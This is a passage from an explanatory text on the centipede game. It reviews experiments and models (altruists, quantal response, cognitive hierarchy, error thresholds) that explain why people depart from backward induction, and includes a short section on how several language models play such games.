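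A failure to quit therefore doesn't show that a player failed to reason, nor does it show good reasoning, since the weakest solvers also continued most of the time. To find out why someone continued, an experimenter needs other evidence, such as what that person expected the opponent to do.

The sample for this comparison is small, since only ten of the perfect solvers had a choice at the first node. Race to 100 is also an easier kind of problem, as Levitt and colleagues acknowledge, because players only work back through their own target totals and never have to predict the opponent's choices. Someone could be good at it and still be poor at predicting other people. However, that would not explain why the two perfect solvers continued at the last node, where there was nothing to predict.

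### What kinds of player account for the results

One game can't show why people continue, because several explanations often predict the same choice. So Iriberri and colleagues gave 151 people in Bilbao 16 different six-move centipede games, with payoffs chosen to make the explanations predict different choices as often as possible. Each person kept the same role throughout and chose in advance where to stop, if at all. They learned nothing about other people's choices until the end, when the experimenters paid them for three games picked at random.

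Choosing in advance shows what people would do at nodes that play might not reach. It could also change their behaviour, and Hu and colleagues designed an experiment to test this. Iriberri and colleagues saw no sign of such a change in their own data, which resembled earlier results from games that people played move by move. In an earlier study of a 12-move game, Rosemarie Nagel and Fang-Fang Tang also asked both players to choose a stopping point simultaneously, and most people did not choose the first one. People therefore depart from the solution even when they don't have to respond to moves as they happen.

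All 16 games have the same backward-induction solution, in which both players stop at every opportunity. The same people nevertheless behaved very differently from one game to another, as these five games show:

| Game | Player 1s who chose their first exit | Player 2s who chose their first exit |
|---|---|---|
| Growing total, with McKelvey and Palfrey's payoffs | 4% | 19% |
| Growing total, but with little for player 1 to gain from continuing | 66% | 20% |
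| Growing total, but with little for player 2 to gain from continuing | 16% | 57% |
| Constant total, with the 1996 payoffs | 22% | 64% |
| Shrinking total | 64% | 71% |

An experimenter who used only the first game or only the last would misjudge what kind of players they had. They might conclude from the first that almost nobody follows the theory, or from the last that most people do. Many explanations predict an early exit when the total shrinks, including some that don't involve backward induction.

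Iriberri and colleagues used all the choices together to estimate what share of people belonged to each of several types. Their main estimates were:

| Type | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Stops at every opportunity, as backward induction prescribes | 8% |
| Responds to a simple guess about the other player | 63% |
| Makes mistakes, but fewer when they are costly, and expects others to do the same | 27% |
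| Hopes for the best possible outcome | 3% |

The second group includes people who reason to different depths. The simplest reasoners, about half of the group, act as if the other player were equally likely to choose any of the four possible plans. Others respond to what these people would do, and a few go one step further. As player 1 in McKelvey and Palfrey's game, the simplest reasoners would always continue. They want as much money as possible and respond sensibly to what they expect the other player to do, but they expect the wrong thing.

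Altruism and dislike of inequality explained very little of how people played. When Iriberri and colleagues allowed for milder versions of these motives, they classified about 14 per cent of people as having them. But the estimated concern for others was so weak that these people would play almost exactly like selfish players who reason backward. McKelvey and Palfrey's idea that selfish players imitate altruists explained little more. It described about a tenth of the subjects, and only if those subjects believed that 68 per cent of other people, rather than 5 per cent, were altruists.

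These shares are less precise than they look. Under the main estimates, people who take only the first step of reasoning choose at random 60 per cent of the time. Because random choices sometimes match the predicted plan, these people follow it in about 55 per cent of games. That is well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but it leaves nearly half of their choices unexplained. A different assumption about errors gives similar totals for the main types, but puts many more people at the first step and fewer at the later ones.

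The finding on generosity is also open to dispute. Healy measured players' utilities and beliefs directly and found that concern for others mattered. Iriberri and colleagues reply that he used only games in which the total payoff grows, where altruism has the largest effect. If they are right, generosity may still matter in real situations where continuing creates a lot of value, but it cannot explain why people also continue when doing so creates little or none.

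### Language models

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, tested eight language models on two six-move centipede games with their reasoning modes switched off. If nobody stopped, both players got 0 in one game and 140 in the other, but the backward induction solution to both is to stop at once. One prompt told the model to make the choice it preferred as a participant, and another asked it to predict what a human participant would do. The results depended more on the model than on the prompt or the game. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B stopped almost every time at most nodes. GPT-5.1 always continued in the game that ended with 140 each, while the later GPT-5.4 always stopped from the third node onwards. Human players varied more and responded to the difference between the two endings. The models'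 choices moved closer to human ones when the prompt included a real person's answers to questions about sharing money. Even so, in the game that ended with nothing, tossing a coin at each node matched human behaviour better than all but two of the models did.

As with people, stopping early is weak evidence of backward induction. GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B looked like two of the most rational players, but each had less than a 23 per cent chance of correctly answering all six questions testing whether it understood the payoffs. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including centipede games of six and ten nodes. Affonso counted stopping at the equilibrium node as a sign of strategic depth and combined it with results from other games in a single score, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. The score was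 higher with reasoning switched on in all three pairs of models he compared. However, a model that continued because it correctly expected its opponent to continue would lose points on this measure. So would all ten of the chess players who made no mistakes in Race to 100 and then moved first in the centipede game.

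## Predicting play when the other player may err

In Rosenthal's million-dollar example, player 1 can take a fixed sum *x* or let player 2 choose between one dollar and nothing. She gets a million dollars if he takes the dollar and nothing if he doesn't. If *p* is the chance that he takes it, letting him choose is worth *p* × 1,000,000 to her on average, which is more than *x* only if *p* is greater than *x*/1,000,000. She therefore needs to be more than 90 per cent sure that he will take the dollar if *x* is 900,000, and more than 99.9 per cent sure if *x* is 999,000.

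These figures assume she cares only about the average amount of money. If she values a guaranteed 900,000 dollars as highly as a 98 per cent chance of a million, she needs *p* to be above 0.98.

Rosenthal proposed treating every game of perfect information in this way. A player assigns a probability to each later choice, as if chance made it, and then works back from the end using average payoffs. To find a probability, she asks which lottery with known odds she would accept in place of the other player's move. If she would swap player 2's choice for a lottery with 97 winning tickets in 100, her *p* is 0.97.

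The other player might depart from the solution because of a slip, or because analysing the whole tree isn't worth the effort. He might also have a different idea of what is rational, or his payoffs might differ from those in the tree. Rosenthal offered no general rule for turning these possibilities into numbers, and he called this a major gap in his method.

### How small errors add up

In Rosenthal's ten-move game, both players get 10 if nobody stops. He supposed that a player chooses the better option with probability 0.5 + 0.4*D*, up to a maximum of 1, where *D* is the difference between the two expected payoffs. A mistake is therefore less likely when it would reduce the player's expected payoff by more. Both players know the rule and expect it to apply to their own later moves too.

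At the last node, player 2 gets 11 by stopping and 10 by continuing, so he stops with probability 0.9. At the ninth, player 1 gets 8 by stopping. If she continues, she expects 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3, so she stops with probability 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.78. Working back to the start gives:

| Node | Player | Payoffs from stopping | Mover's payoff from stopping | Mover's expected payoff from continuing | Chance of stopping |
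|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | (7, 11) | 11 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 1 | (8, 8) | 8 | 7.30 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 2 | (5, 9) | 9 | 8.64 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 1 | (6, 6) | 6 | 6.01 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 2 | (3, 7) | 7 | 7.45 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 1 | (4, 4) | 4 | 5.04 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2 | (1, 5) | 5 | 7.03 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | (2, 2) | 2 | 4.95 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | (−1, 3) | 3 | 7.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 4.95 | 0 |

Without errors, stopping would be better than continuing by 1 at every node. The last player errs one time in ten, which reduces that advantage to 0.7 at the ninth node. Player 1 therefore errs more often there, which reduces the advantage at the eighth node to 0.36. At the seventh node, continuing is slightly better. Nobody stops at the first four nodes, and about nine games in ten end between the fifth and eighth nodes.

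Even if we replace 0.4 with 0.49, so that the last player errs only once in a hundred times, player 1 still expects 0.66 from continuing at the first node and gets 0 from stopping. If we replace it with 0.5, the last player never errs, and both players stop at every node.

The errors add up because each one makes the next more likely. If every player instead erred exactly one time in ten, however much they lost by it, stopping would still be better by about 0.7 at every node before the last. So we need to know both how often the last player errs and whether people err more often when they have less to lose.

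The coefficient also depends on the unit of payoff. If we doubled all the payoffs, we would have to halve the 0.4 to get the same predictions.

Under Rosenthal's rule, errors do not build up in the same way in the chain-store game, although he expected them to do so and deter most of the challengers. The rest of the game is the same whether the store fights or cooperates in a town, so cooperating is always better by 2 and the chance of a mistake never grows. To explain deterrence, we have to assume that challengers expect more fighting after they have seen some, as they do in Kreps and Wilson's model.

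### A few players who always continue

We can calculate how few altruists McKelvey and Palfrey's explanation of their results requires. Let α be the share of altruists, the players who always continue. In the four-move game, stopping at each successive move pays (0.40, 0.10), (0.20, 0.80), (1.60, 0.40) and (0.80, 3.20) dollars. If nobody stops, the payoffs are (6.40, 1.60). As in the *Checkmate* game, continuing at any node before the last is worthwhile if the other player will continue with probability above 1/7.

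Suppose that the other players are selfish and never err, and that α is below 1/7:

1. A selfish player 2 stops at the fourth node. Player 1 is therefore willing to continue at the third only if at least 1/7 of the player 2s who get that far are altruists.
2. If every selfish player 2 stopped at the second node, only altruists would get past it. Player 1 would then continue at the third node, so a selfish player 2 would have done better to continue too. If they all continued, altruists would be too rare and player 1 would stop. In equilibrium, just enough of them continue to make the share of altruists exactly 1/7. The total share of player 2s who continue is therefore 7α.
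3. A selfish player 1 continues at the first node if 7α is greater than 1/7, which means that α is greater than 1/49, or about 2 per cent.

If α is 5 per cent, 35 per cent of player 2s continue at the second node. A selfish player 1 expects 0.35 × 1.60 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.69 dollars from continuing at the first node, compared with 0.40 from stopping. By the same reasoning, the required share of altruists falls to 1/343, or about 0.3 per cent, in the six-move version.

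### Errors that depend on their cost

In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), McKelvey and Palfrey explained the same experiment without altruists. In their agent quantal response equilibrium, players make errors like those in Rosenthal's example and correctly anticipate how often others will make them. With two options, the usual formula is

Chance of stopping = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ*D*)),

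where *D* is the expected payoff from stopping minus the expected payoff from continuing. The parameter λ measures how strongly choices respond to payoffs. At λ = 0, players toss a coin, and as λ grows, they come closer to always choosing the better option. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace such formulas to experiments in which people compared two lights or two sounds. Their answers were less consistent when the difference was small.

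For the four-move game, McKelvey and Palfrey estimated λ at 1.70, with payoffs in dollars. At the last node, *D* is 3.20 − 1.60 = 1.60, so player 2 stops with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2.72)) = 0.94. Continuing at the third node is therefore worth 0.94 × 0.80 + 0.06 × 6.40, or about 1.15 dollars, to player 1. She gets 1.60 by stopping, so she stops with probability 0.68. We can solve the rest of the tree in the same way. The table compares the results with the choices that McKelvey and Palfrey's erratum (2015) reports:

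| Node | Observed share who stopped | Model with 5% altruists and no errors | Quantal response, λ = 1.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 38% | 65% | 32% |
| 3 | 64% | 86% | 68% |
| 4 | 75% | 86% | 94% |

The quantal-response model predicts play closely in the middle of the game but predicts far too much stopping at the first node. In the six-move game, it predicts that 24 per cent of player 1s stop at once, but fewer than 1 per cent did. The estimate of λ also falls to 0.61 in that game, so a value estimated from one game may not predict play well in another, even when the payoffs follow the same pattern.

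Philip Haile and two co-authors objected in 2008 that quantal response could fit any behaviour. Goeree and colleagues explain that this is true only if the errors can systematically favour one option. If errors affect both options equally, players must choose the better one at least half the time. It would therefore be evidence against the model if most player 2s continued at the last node, where they have no later moves to predict.

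### Players who reason to different depths

In the models so far, players are right about how often others err. Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, drop that assumption. In their dynamic cognitive hierarchy, level-0 players choose at random at every node. A player at any higher level *k* makes the best choice given their beliefs, but thinks that everyone else is at a lower level. If *p*(*j*) is the true share of players at level *j*, a level-*k* player initially believes that the chance of facing level *j* is

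*p*(*j*) / (*p*(0) + *p*(1) + ... + *p*(*k* − 1)), for each *j* below *k*.

A level-1 player thinks that everyone else tosses a coin. In a linear centipede game, suppose that the current smaller payoff is *s*, so stopping gives the player *s* + 1. If the player continues, the opponent stops with probability 1/2, leaving the player with *s* + *c*. Otherwise, the player can stop next time and get *s* + 1 + 2*c*. The average is

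½(*s* + *c*) + ½(*s* + 1 + 2*c*) = *s* + ½ + 1½*c*.

The expected payoff from continuing once and then stopping is greater than the *s* + 1 from stopping immediately if *c* is greater than 1/3. With *c* = 0.8, for example, player 1 gets 1 by stopping at the first node and expects 1.7 from continuing once and then stopping. With *c* = 0.2, she expects only 0.8 from continuing. If *c* is between 1/3 and 1, a level-1 player continues at every node except the last, although the backward induction solution is to stop at every node.

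Level-2 players also learn about the other player during the game. Suppose level 1 is 1.25 times as common as level 0. A level-2 player 1 then starts by believing that player 2 is at level 0 with probability 1/2.25, or 44 per cent. In the six-move game with *c* = 0.8, a level-1 player 2 continues at both of his first two nodes, but a level-0 player does so only a quarter of the time. If the game reaches the fifth node, player 1 lowers her estimate to 0.44 × 0.25/(0.44 × 0.25 + 0.56), or about 17 per cent.

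Only a level-0 player 2 ever continues at the last node, and does so half the time. Player 1 now puts the chance that player 2 will continue at about 8 per cent. She gets 4.2 if she stops. If she continues, she gets 5.8 if player 2 also continues and 4 if player 2 stops, so the chance must be above 0.2/1.8, or about 11 per cent, for continuing to be better. She therefore stops. If she had kept her original belief, she would have put the chance at 22 per cent and continued.

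Ho and Su (2010), in *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games*, let players learn between games but not during one. Better reasoners stop earlier in their model, so if players also learned during a game, a player 2 who saw an unexpected continuation would conclude that player 1 reasons less well and would continue more often. They say this generally contradicts the data. In Lin and Palfrey's model, random players often stop early, so continuing can be a sign of a better reasoner. Learning between games also matters. In McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move game, 28 per cent of first-round games ended by the second node, compared with 58 per cent in the tenth round.

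### Choosing move by move or in advance

Lin and Palfrey's model predicts that people will play differently if an experimenter asks for their plans in advance. In a six-move game, a random player choosing move by move has a 1/2 chance of stopping at the first opportunity. The chance is the same if the player picks at random from all eight full strategies, because four of them begin with stopping. Reduced strategies merge full strategies that differ only in what the player would do after already stopping. This leaves four strategies, one of which stops at the first opportunity, so the chance falls to 1/4. Level-1 players expect this, so they and the players at higher levels have more reason to continue. Battigalli, in *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form*, traces the effect to this merging.

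Hu and colleagues tested the prediction with 192 people at two Californian universities. Each person played six six-move centipede games in three ways: move by move, by choosing a full plan, and by choosing a reduced plan. The move-by-move games always came last because players inevitably learn the results of those games. The other two methods came in either order, without feedback. People kept the same role and met a new opponent in each game played by the same method. The experimenters paid them for one randomly chosen game from each method.

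Two games were linear, and two had a constant total, with each continuation multiplying the smaller payoff by *c*. In the two exponential games, both payoffs doubled with each continuation, and the larger was 2.5 or 4 times the smaller. Hu and colleagues chose these numbers after a pilot study with 16 people in Taiwan. Based on the pilot, they predicted a large effect in one game of each kind and a small effect in the other.

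The table gives the average node at which the games ended, counting a game as 7 if nobody stopped. For the two kinds of plan, Hu and colleagues paired the same people who had played each other in the move-by-move games.

| Game | Move-by-move games that ended at node 1 | Average end, move by move | Average end, full plans | Average end, reduced plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, *c* = 0.5 | 9% | 4.60 | 4.31 | 4.91 |
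| Linear, *c* = 0.8 | 3% | 5.40 | 5.49 | 5.38 |
| Exponential, ratio 2.5 | 2% | 5.36 | 5.34 | 5.39 |
| Exponential, ratio 4 | 2% | 4.65 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| Constant total, *c* = 0.4 | 79% | 1.23 | 1.51 | 1.41 |
| Constant total, *c* = 0.8 | 36% | 1.92 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| All six | 22% | 3.86 | 3.86 | 4.00 |

Overall, people stopped later with reduced plans than with either other method, as predicted. The difference is statistically significant but only about a seventh of a move. In the linear game with *c* = 0.8, people stopped slightly earlier with reduced plans, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The pilot also did not correctly predict which games would have the largest effects. In two of the three games where Hu and colleagues expected a large effect, they found no significant difference between any of the methods.

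They then compared the cognitive hierarchy with quantal response, and with a combined model from Lin (2022), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*. In the combined model, players reason to different depths and also make errors that depend on their cost. The table shows each model's log-likelihood, where a number closer to zero means a better fit:

| Choices | Cognitive hierarchy | Quantal response | Combined |
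|---|---|---|---|
| Move by move | −1,009 | −975 | −920 |
| Full plans | −1,939 | −1,789 | −1,786 |
| Reduced plans | −1,311 | −1,194 | −1,166 |
| All together | −4,270 | −3,986 | −3,927 |

The combined model fits best, although its advantage over quantal response is not significant for full plans. When Hu and colleagues fitted it to the pilot data, it also identified the two games with the clearest effects. This is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because they tried the combined model only after the first model had failed.

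Adding errors to the hierarchy also lowers the estimated share of people at level 0 from 29 per cent to about 2 per cent. We therefore can't take the estimated levels as a direct measure of how far people think ahead.

None of these three models includes concern for the other player, but play at the last node suggests that something like it matters. In the exponential game with ratio 4, player 2 could stop there for 512 points or continue for 256, giving player 1 another 896. A point was worth 2 cents, so continuing cost player 2 5.12 dollars if the experimenters picked that game for payment. Of the 21 player 2s who reached this node in move-by-move play, 7 continued. With the λ that Hu and colleagues estimated from all the data, quantal response predicts that only about 2 per cent would continue.

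### How much error would reverse the first move

You can check how far to rely on a solution by first solving the tree without errors and finding the later choice on which the first move depends. You can then calculate how often the other player would have to choose differently for the best first move to change.

In a centipede game, let *s* be player 1's payoff from stopping, *l* her payoff if she continues and player 2 stops, and *h* her payoff if he continues and she stops next time. Continuing once is better than stopping if the chance that he continues is above

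(*s* − *l*) / (*h* − *l*).

In the *Checkmate* game this is 1/7, or about 14 per cent. If his error rate could reasonably be estimated at either 5 or 25 per cent, the solution doesn't justify advising her to stop. Ann's decision to drop her idea when the buyer offers 7 is more secure. She loses 2 if Bob leaves and gains 5 if he builds, so she should pay for the design only if the probability that he builds is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Bob expects her to sell, in which case he would get 2 less by building than by leaving.

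We can try this test on the move-by-move games of Hu and colleagues by comparing each threshold with what player 2s did at the second node:

| Game | Chance of continuing that player 1 needs | Share of player 2s who continued | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, *c* = 0.5 | 33% | 92% | Continue |
| Linear, *c* = 0.8 | 11% | 96% | Continue |
| Exponential, ratio 2.5 | 6% | 99% | Continue |
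| Exponential, ratio 4 | 14% | 94% | Continue |
| Constant total, *c* = 0.4 | 42% | 10% (2 of 20) | Stop |
| Constant total, *c* = 0.8 | 36% | 33% (20 of 61) | Too close to call |

Backward induction prescribes stopping at once in all six games, which would have been poor advice in four of them and good advice in one. A player who knew only the error thresholds could not have told where the advice was good and where it was poor, because the threshold in the linear game with *c* = 0.5 is almost as high as in the constant-total games. She would also have needed evidence of how people play games with growing and constant totals.

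A longer tree requires repeating the calculation with errors at every later node. In Rosenthal's game, a 1 per cent error at the last node was enough to reverse the choice to stop at the first node, even though the threshold there is 1/3, which makes stopping look fairly safe. A fixed error rate and one that falls as the payoff lost by a mistake grows can lead to opposite advice, so it helps to try both.

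Trying a range of error rates is also better than borrowing one from a single experiment. Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, fitted a model in which reasoning can go wrong at each step. The best-fitting error rate was about 0.06 for McKelvey and Palfrey's data and 0.19 for a later experiment with the same game. If the first move stays the same across that range, the exact rate doesn't matter. If the move changes, stating the error rate at which it changes lets readers compare that rate with what they know about the other player.
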